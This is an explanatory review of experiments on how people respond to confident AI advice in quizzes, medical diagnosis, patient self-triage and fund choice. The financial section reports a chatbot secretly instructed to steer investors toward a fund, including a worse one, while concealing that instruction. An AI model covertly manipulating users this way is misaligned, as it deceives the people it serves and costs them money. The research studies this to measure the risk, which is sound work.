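Chatbots rarely label each answer with how likely it is to be right, so users have to judge that from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this in experiments with 301 US adults. Participants read a question with an answer and explanation from one of three models (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o), then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

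The largest difference was in discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The models' internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the model, while participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. The probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations did not convey it.

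Steyvers and colleagues call this the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that participants' estimates matched the models' accuracy less closely than the models' internal probabilities did. On multiple-choice questions, the gap arose mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

The evidence for the calibration gap is weaker. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low internal confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the multiple-choice questions right and PaLM2 50%. Participants may have based their estimates on how chatbots do with ordinary questions. That would not explain the discrimination gap, which depends only on whether participants gave higher estimates to right answers than to wrong ones.

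In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Participants were more confident in the answer when they read more text, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. A detailed answer about a pension or chest pain may likewise seem reliable just because it is long. The researchers point out that people also prefer longer explanations, so preference training may lead models to write them.

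The experiments also varied the wording of the answers. Participants were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure," more confident in those that said "somewhat sure," and most confident in those that said "sure." So people do respond to expressed uncertainty. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, both gaps were smaller.

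But better judgements about the answers did not lead to better choices. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on an answer, even when they could see it was doubtful. Outside the laboratory, they could have asked someone who knew more, which is one reason to test remedies in more realistic settings.

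### Following wrong answers from ChatGPT

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult a chatbot. Their first experiment gave 359 people seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10.

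Of the 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, inside the survey. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It presented the wrong answers confidently.

People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

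Of the 359 people, the 80% figure covers only those with access to ChatGPT, and only the questions on which they consulted it and its answer was wrong. Of all the questions on which its answer was wrong, people consulted it and followed it on about 42% ($0.528 \times 0.798$).

Many of them would also have made the same mistake alone, since people without ChatGPT got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy is therefore a better guide to over-reliance. If access to ChatGPT made a difference only when people used it, each consultation that gave a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about

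$$\frac{45.8 - 31.5}{0.528} \approx 27 \text{ percentage points}$$

When ChatGPT gave a wrong answer, about 27 of every 100 people who consulted it ended up wrong when their own judgement would have been right. The others who followed the wrong answer did no worse than they would have alone, though a little arithmetic would have exposed the error. By the same calculation, a correct answer raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points, so access to ChatGPT helped overall even though half of its answers were wrong.

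In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer questions right, but there was no clear sign that they followed wrong advice more often.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of ChatGPT's wrong answers when they consulted it, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They still followed most of the wrong answers, and their accuracy was 45.5% on questions where ChatGPT was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they had to answer without it. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, we can't tell which made the difference.

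Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender," meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The results clearly show that people adopted the answers, but it's less clear how much they scrutinised them, because some may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The researchers also didn't vary how confident ChatGPT sounded, so their experiments don't show how much its confidence contributed. The best evidence on that comes from the studies that changed the labels or the wording.

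In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people as they solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Participants who over-relied most tended to skip the instructions and paste in whole blocks of text. Some hesitated over an error and asked the chatbot about it, then accepted it anyway. Users in Biswas and Lin's chat logs who asked for support or disputed an answer may not have been checking it effectively either. The experiment probably encouraged reliance, though, because participants had to use the chatbot and the time limits made it hard to finish without it.

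### Confidence in oneself

AI advice can also make people more confident in their own answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% among people with access to ChatGPT and 65.3% among people who worked alone. Accuracy rose less, from about 46% to 51%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from roughly 20 points to 26. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

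*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found a similar effect when people planned everyday events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. In the first study, 200 people chose whether to see advice generated by ChatGPT. Those who asked for it became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves. The two groups may have differed from the start, so a second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

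Some extra confidence is reasonable if the advice is good. But the researchers had removed an important planning step from each piece of advice, and people who used the advice wrote more detailed plans without noticing the missing step. In the first study, they missed it despite a $10 bonus for the most complete plan and an on-screen warning that AI systems can make mistakes. We can't tell whether the warning helped a little, because every group saw it.

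A missing step is probably harder to notice than a false statement. The reply about ibuprofen, for example, contains no false sentence for the man with the sore back to question. If the advice also makes him feel that he understands his condition, he may be less likely to ask a pharmacist. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier research in which people sought less advice when they were confident in their own abilities, but did not test in their own experiments whether people stopped looking for help.

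### Who is most susceptible

Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor of whether people follow its advice. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, people with higher trust were more likely to consult ChatGPT and, when they did, to follow it. In the first experiment, a person one standard deviation above another in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. However, participants reported their trust after finishing the questions, so using the chatbot could also have affected their trust.

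The evidence on intelligence is mixed. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers, but the second experiment found no clear link between test scores and following the chatbot's advice.

Feeling knowledgeable about a subject didn't help much either. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right with those who expected to do worse. With GPT-3.5, the first group had an AUROC of 0.600 and the second 0.579, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were based on people's own estimates of their knowledge, so real expertise might still help.

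It is unclear whether enjoying hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, protects people from bad advice that sounds sure. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with more of this trait used ChatGPT less and did better on questions where it was wrong. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, such people seemed more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain. This makes sense because someone who understands how unpredictable share prices are should be suspicious of a confident forecast, but has no reason to distrust a doctor who is sure that an arm is broken. The conflict with Price and Stone remains unexplained,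 but one possible reason is that liking to think and stopping to question an answer are different traits.

### Puzzles and high-stakes choices

Puzzles and quizzes are good for showing that confident advice affects behaviour, because researchers know the right answer and can control what advice people get. They are much less useful for estimating how often people will make bad decisions about their health or money.

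One problem with these experiments is that their AI advisers were wrong unusually often. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, as were the scripted suggestions in Fregosi's study. Someone whose own chatbot is usually right has good reason to expect the same in the laboratory. If people follow 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers, they will follow a wrong answer in 8% of consultations when the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and in 40% when it is wrong half the time. People may be less alert when errors are rare, though, so the 80% might not stay the same.

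The stakes were also low. A patient has much more to lose than a 20-cent bonus, and Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that people may check more when mistakes have consequences. But patients may also be frightened or in pain, and they often can't check an answer by thinking harder, as they could with a logic puzzle that contains everything needed to solve it. The man with the sore back can't work out that ibuprofen interacts with his blood thinner if he has never heard of the interaction.

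People in these experiments mostly had to decide at once and on their own. Outside the experiments, a saver can wait a week, read a fund's documents or ask a relative. Most respondents to the FCA survey said they had compared the AI's suggestion with other information. Patients can call a doctor, who may catch a mistake but may also be using AI. Trials with physicians and patients come closer to these everyday conditions.

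## What happens when doctors and patients rely on AI advice?

In trials, wrong AI advice has misled doctors, though access to AI has more often improved their answers than made them worse. Doctors should be harder to mislead than people solving puzzles for a small bonus, since doctors can judge a diagnosis for themselves. Many safeguards, including some laws on medical AI, depend on them to catch a system's mistakes.

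### Doctors and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave wrong advice to doctors who had learned to look out for it. The 44 physicians, all working in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references.

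The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations without errors and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
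|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate what a wrong recommendation did, because half of the cases in the second group came with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the change in the reasoning score on those cases, $d$, follows from

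$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times d = -14.0$$

which gives a loss of 28 points. Some physicians also never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician puts the share who consulted ChatGPT at about 70% in both groups. If they consulted it on the same share of cases, wrong advice cost those who read it about 40 points ($28/0.7$) compared with right advice.

Some of these physicians would have missed the diagnosis anyway, so not all of that loss is over-reliance. We don't know how many, because every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT. Shaw and Nave's first experiment included people working without a chatbot. Only a little over a third of the performance gap between people given right and wrong advice came from wrong advice making people do worse than those working alone. The split for physicians could be quite different.

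Deliberately putting errors in AI advice is still the clearest way to show that wrong advice causes wrong diagnoses. If researchers only observed doctors using a chatbot, the chatbot would probably be wrong most often on difficult cases, which the doctors might have misdiagnosed anyway. Assigning the errors at random removes that problem.

What the method can't do is estimate how often AI misleads doctors in a clinic. The advice was wrong in half of the cases, and people chose the errors, which may have been easier or harder to spot than the ones GPT-4o makes by itself. The physicians also had no patient to examine and no test results to wait for. And since everyone had the training, the trial shows only that 20 hours of it did not prevent the problem, not that it was useless. (A later trial with 72 physicians tested whether a behavioural nudge would help, as *Mitigating Automation Bias in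 Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports.)

An earlier experiment on mammograms found an even larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

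Researchers can also study advice that contains a model's own mistakes. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a study in which radiologists received advice written by GPT-4, with its errors and hallucinations left in. They did best when the advice included step-by-step reasoning, possibly because they could see where the reasoning went wrong. This design is closer to ordinary use, but it makes the effect of bad advice harder to separate from the difficulty of the case.

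### Doctors who did better with AI

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions but no planted errors. The physician and the AI each analysed a written case. The AI then pointed out where the two analyses disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

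Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85% on average. Others answered first, and consulting the AI then raised their score from 75% to 82%. A second look at a case might raise a score a little even without AI, but that can't explain the first group's high score.

The physicians who answered first provide the more useful evidence on reliance, because their own judgement is on record. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, out of 146. (The paper reports no change in another 83, which makes 147.) The sizes of the changes favour the AI even more. The gains add up to 102 points on the marking scale and the losses to 13:

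$$(8\times4)+(5\times3)+(16\times2)+(23\times1)=102 \qquad (11\times1)+(1\times2)=13$$

The 12 cases, about 8% of the total, are the closest this trial comes to a count of over-reliance. They count as over-reliance only if the AI's comments caused the change for the worse, and they don't include physicians who kept a wrong answer because the AI agreed with them.

That kind of agreement may have been common. When physicians answered first, the AI had access to their diagnoses, and in 48% of a sample of those cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion is worth less if it draws on the first. Yet almost all the physicians said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

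How physicians use a chatbot seems to matter as well as whether they have one. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, used the same cases and marking scheme with an ordinary version of GPT-4 and found no significant improvement, even though the model alone scored far higher than the physicians. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the special instructions. That is plausible, but by then physicians had also had longer to get used to chatbots.

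A trial in Pakistan found a much larger benefit. Researchers gave 58 physicians six written cases, and those with access to a language model averaged 71.4% for reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). Less experienced physicians gained the most. If the physicians in Qazi's trial would have scored anywhere near 42.6% alone, even those given flawed advice did better than they would have without it. The two trials' scores aren't directly comparable, since the cases and marking may have differed. But the 84.9% in Qazi's trial was the score with good advice, so it doesn't show how physicians would have done alone.

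AI can therefore help doctors on average and still mislead them when it is wrong. Let $G$ be the points that right advice adds to a doctor's score, $D$ the gap between right and wrong advice, and $e$ the share of advice that is wrong. Compared with working alone, the average change is

$$(1-e)\,G + e\,(G-D) = G - eD$$

Suppose that right advice adds 10 points and that $D$ is 28, as estimated above. Advice that is wrong 10% of the time then raises the average score by about 7 points, while advice that is wrong half the time lowers it by 4. The break-even point is an error rate of about 36%. The 10 points are an assumption. To measure both numbers properly, a trial would need to give one group of doctors right advice, another wrong advice and a third no advice.

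There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. This is somewhat reassuring about wholesale copying, but such a comparison could easily miss a few serious cases in which a doctor followed a bad suggestion.

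### What a confident answer leaves out

An average score can also hide the difference between an untidy list of diagnoses and a missed emergency. *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated) introduced a benchmark that weights errors by how much harm they could do. It is based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians changed details to protect the patients and chose 100 cases across ten specialties. They also made ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the right advice.

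For each case, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should recommend the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means a doctor should not recommend it, so doing so is an error of commission. Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain, and neither recommending nor omitting them counts as an error. Errors at the ends of the scale, such as omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1, count as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

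The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. They assessed what could happen to a patient if someone carried out the AI's plan exactly as written and did nothing else, rather than counting patients who were harmed. Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the system. The clinical tools did better as a group than the leading general models.

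More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and found potential severe harm in 37% of cases. Such an adviser can only make errors of omission, so in those cases all three experts saw something that would be dangerous to leave out. Every AI system did better than this. Comparing AI advice with no advice may be fair for someone who can't see a specialist for months, but not for a patient who would otherwise have called a doctor.

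The benchmark's overall score shows how an answer can fail without containing a false sentence. It combines precision, $P$, the share of the recommendations that experts considered appropriate, with recall, $R$, the share of the appropriate actions that the answer included:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Severe items have a weight of 24, moderate ones 8 and mild ones 1. Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, one severe to omit, one moderate and two mild, for a total weight of 34. If an answer recommends all but the severe one and adds nothing inappropriate, its precision is 100%, but its recall is only $10/34$, or 29%, and its $F_1$ score is 45%. A patient who looked up every recommendation in that answer would find each one sound.

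Omissions are a problem for anyone who wants AI to express uncertainty. A chatbot can attach a perfectly calibrated confidence level to each thing it recommends, but it can't attach one to a blood test it never mentions, so the reader has nothing to doubt. Colombatto's participants overlooked a missing step in a plan for a camping trip, even though they knew roughly what a camping trip involves. Patients may not know which tests to expect.

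The 80% figure would probably be lower if the marking gave credit for what a competent reader would fill in. The researchers used language models to mark the answers, and although the marking agreed closely with physicians', it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might well add without prompting. A patient reading alone might not know to add them.

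Other tests have produced similar results. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from omission and harm from commission, and all six scored higher for omission. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while average commission harm was below 0.5 for four models and about 0.6 for the other two. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. The main evaluator, Anthropic's Claude Opus, was also one of the models tested and received the best omission score, so the ranking of the models deserves less trust than the overall pattern.

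Models also tend to leave out alternative diagnoses. Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases. Medical Economics reported that the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete information, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors use this list to keep track of what they don't yet know. If a model names only one condition and is wrong, the reader has no other possibility to look into.

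### Physicians who ignored good advice

The NOHARM researchers also tested 101 US generalist physicians on the same cases. Each physician wrote plans for six patients. For two patients they could use search engines and medical references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't, but even with AI they scored lower than many of the models did alone. Only 72 of them messaged the chatbot the researchers supplied, and when they used it, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often made an appropriate recommendation that the physician then left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of the AI's recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' original plans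 and GPT-5.4's suggestions, because each included things the other had missed.

This is mostly under-reliance, the opposite of what Qazi and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, because a doctor can accept a chatbot's wrong main diagnosis and still skip half of its correct suggestions about follow-up tests, since the diagnosis answers the question and the rest looks optional. Telling doctors either to trust AI more or to trust it less would fix one of these mistakes but make the other worse.

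The comparison with models also puts the physicians at a slight disadvantage. Every case began with a generalist asking a specialist for help, so the questions were deliberately ones that generalists find difficult. The marking favours complete lists, which models write in seconds and doctors tend not to write. The researchers gave both nearly the same instructions to be thorough, but acknowledge that doctors may not see every item of counselling as part of the task. None of this explains why physicians left recommendations that were on the screen out of their plans.

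### How patients judge medical answers

Patients are even less likely to notice what is wrong or missing in AI advice. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, later published in *NEJM AI*) tested whether the public can tell good medical answers from bad ones. The researchers took 150 questions that people had asked on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of 56% of the AI's answers as high and 44% as low.

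In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions and their answers without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written each answer. They said whether each answer was valid and rated other aspects of it from 1 to 5.

| | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
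| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. The AI answers averaged slightly higher on every measure, but the differences could be due to chance. People rated high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness, but not on whether they would follow the advice. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were right about half the time, and were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

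Physicians rated each answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. An answer that one physician rated accurate and three rated maybe accurate still counted as "low accuracy", so some answers in that group may have been vague or incomplete rather than false.

The physicians also knew they were marking an AI. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they saw no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who did know rated the AI's answers much lower. So either the original physicians were too hard on the AI, or the answers on HealthTap had faults too. Either way, the public's ratings look more reasonable. The doctors' answers also weren't their best work. Some were hurried notes full of typing errors, and people found them harder to understand than the AI's.

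A fluent answer of doubtful accuracy was still about as persuasive as a real doctor's reply. But participants were imagining someone else's problem and only said what they would do. GPT-3 is also old. Current models make fewer mistakes, but they write at least as fluently, so there is no obvious reason for their remaining mistakes to be easier to spot.

### Patients in conversation with a chatbot

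Rating a finished answer leaves out most of what happens when someone asks a chatbot for help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to act as the patient. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's.

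When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and people without a chatbot had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the group without chatbots.

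The conversations show where the knowledge went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full description | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

So the right condition never came up roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Like the man with the sore back, patients often don't know which facts matter, which is why doctors take a history.

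Even when the right condition came up in the conversation, participants often left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Steyvers and colleagues found that people had the same trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones with quiz questions.

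Little of this fits the definition of over-reliance. A participant who never received the right suggestion had nothing correct to follow, and one who received it but left it out was under-relying on the model. The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is therefore a poor measure of how much people trust chatbots. Much of the gap arises because participants don't know which details to give and the chatbot doesn't prompt for them.

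Some participants also relied too much on the AI. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, dangerous bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone with a real haemorrhage who followed the second piece of advice could die. Another participant explained their decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident." People without chatbots were better at naming conditions, so some chatbot users would probably have done better with the NHS website.

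The three models are now more than two years behind the best, and the cases were invented and involved common conditions, with nobody in pain. Newer models know more medicine, but the old ones already knew enough for these cases, so a lack of knowledge didn't hold people back. A model that asks better questions would help. Maximin Lange of King's College London and colleagues have built a framework that raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. They have tested it only on written cases, so we don't know whether real patients would give better information in reply to those questions than in their first message.

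Developers can't easily find out how well people will do with AI advice without recruiting people to test it. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the patients, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results on a given case barely predicted how real people would do on it. Exam scores were no better a predictor. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the corresponding case right.

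### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known case of a patient who came to harm after taking a chatbot's advice, though nobody can check what the chatbot said. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online, and used it for three months. Bromide is toxic when it builds up in the body. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks before he recovered.

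The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what the man asked, whether he mentioned food, or whether ChatGPT's answer included a warning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have received an answer that was correct for cleaning but didn't warn him against eating bromide. He may also have received a warning and ignored it.

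## What happens when people take money advice from AI?

Someone who follows bad advice about a pension may not see the result for thirty years, and even then a rising market can hide the mistake. By contrast, the man who ate bromide was in hospital within three months, and his doctors could find the cause.

Overconfidence in financial forecasts is hard to catch. Suppose a chatbot tells savers that a share fund is 90% likely to rise next year, when the real chance is 70%. If the fund rises, the savers will think the chatbot was right. If each year's result is independent of the last, the chatbot has about a one in three chance of looking right three years running ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). A single fall wouldn't expose the mistake either, since a 90% forecast should fail one year in ten.

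Advice that costs a little every year is even harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot's portfolio earns one percentage point a year less, on average, than a better one, and the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of five points. After $n$ years, the average gap has a standard error of $5/\sqrt{n}$ points. By the usual rule of thumb, the average must be two standard errors from zero before we can rule out luck:

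$$1 = 2 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 100$$

A saver would need a century of results to be reasonably sure that one portfolio was earning one percentage point a year less than another. Yet over thirty years, $10,000 would grow to about $43,000 in the worse portfolio instead of $57,000 in the better one, if the better one earned 6% a year.

A company can't judge its AI's financial advice simply by pooling the results of many users. If 10,000 savers buy the same fund, they all gain or lose together, so a year of their results is closer to a single test of the advice, whereas the recoveries of 10,000 patients who follow the same medical advice are mostly separate tests.

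Few savers can tell whether AI advice has cost them money, because they don't know what they would have earned without it. They may blame a chatbot for losses caused by a market crash or credit it with gains from a boom. Surveys of self-reported losses therefore need caution, especially when they come from companies that sell human advice or rival products, since those companies benefit from a high figure.

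Some financial advice can be judged before its outcome is known. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) distinguishes a decision's external uncertainty (how far its outcome depends on unpredictable events) from its verifiability (whether an established principle can show that a recommendation is good). If two funds hold the same shares, for example, the one with lower total costs is the better buy whatever happens to share prices.

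### Choosing between two funds

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index and differed only in their fees, so that luck could not affect which was the better choice.

Here is a simpler version of the choice. Fund A takes 1 from every payment and 10% of the pot at the end, while Fund B takes 2 from every payment and 5% at the end. If a saver pays in $x$ each time and $G$ stands for the total growth of all the payments, the final pots are

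$$A = (x-1)\times 0.90 \times G \qquad B = (x-2)\times 0.95 \times G$$

Both pots contain the same $G$, so the market can't change which is larger. They are equal when $0.90x - 0.90 = 0.95x - 1.90$, which gives $x = 20$. Before growth, Fund A is better with payments of 10 (8.1 against 7.6), and Fund B is better with payments of 40 (36.1 against 35.1).

In the experiment, Fund A charged 2 per payment and 9% at the end, while Fund B charged 6 per payment and 3% at the end. Fund A was better for payments up to 66, and Fund B for payments of 67 or more. Each person made six payments of up to 100, and the index rose 30% or fell 10% in each period. With payments of 100 each time, someone in the worse fund could end up with 1,479 if the index always rose, while someone in the better fund could end up with 385 if it always fell. People who judged their choice by the final pot could easily reach the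 wrong conclusion about which fund was better.

The 2,300 investors earned real money based on how much their savings grew. They first decided how much to pay in, then saw the fees and chose a fund, either alone or after exchanging messages with a human or chatbot adviser. For each investor, the researchers randomly picked the fund that the adviser would promote. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, was told to steer people towards that fund and never to mention this instruction. Human advisers earned a commission if the investor chose the promoted fund.

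Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with each adviser.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The ordinary chatbot raised the share of people who chose well by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. We can measure over-reliance because the study included people without advice, 63.7% of whom chose well. At least 46% of the people who would have chosen well alone ($29.3/63.7$) chose badly after the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

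The formula for doctors, $G - eD$, also works here, with $G$ now meaning the gain from right advice rather than the growth of the payments. Right advice adds 23.6 points and the gap between right and wrong advice is 52.8 points, so the chatbot helps on average if it promotes the wrong fund less than about 45% of the time. GPT-5 mini could do far better than that, picking the better fund in 99% of 1,000 tests when the researchers asked for it without telling the model what to promote. The danger in this experiment therefore came from the instructions rather than from an inability to identify the better fund.

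Knowing more about money gave only limited protection against bad advice. Investors who made larger payments tended to have higher financial literacy, and 87.7% of them chose the better fund unaided. When the ordinary chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell to 48.4%. Among those who made smaller payments, only 28.1% chose the better fund unaided, perhaps because they looked at the percentage fee and ignored the fixed one. Good advice raised that share to 74.4% with the ordinary chatbot and 85.6% with the bank's.

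Disclosing the bank's interest did not noticeably reduce its chatbot's influence on investors. They knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice, but not which fund earned it. This gave them a reason to be careful, but they couldn't tell which recommendation to distrust. A notice that the bank earned more from Fund A might have worked better. The experiment also can't rule out a modest benefit from the disclosure. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, people who saw the disclosure chose well 0.8 percentage points more often than those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to +9 points.

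In this test of persuasion, Greubel and colleagues changed which fund the chatbot promoted but not how sure it sounded, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of stated confidence. A confident tone may not explain why the chatbot persuaded more people than the human advisers did, since the humans scored higher on a measure of confident, high-status language.

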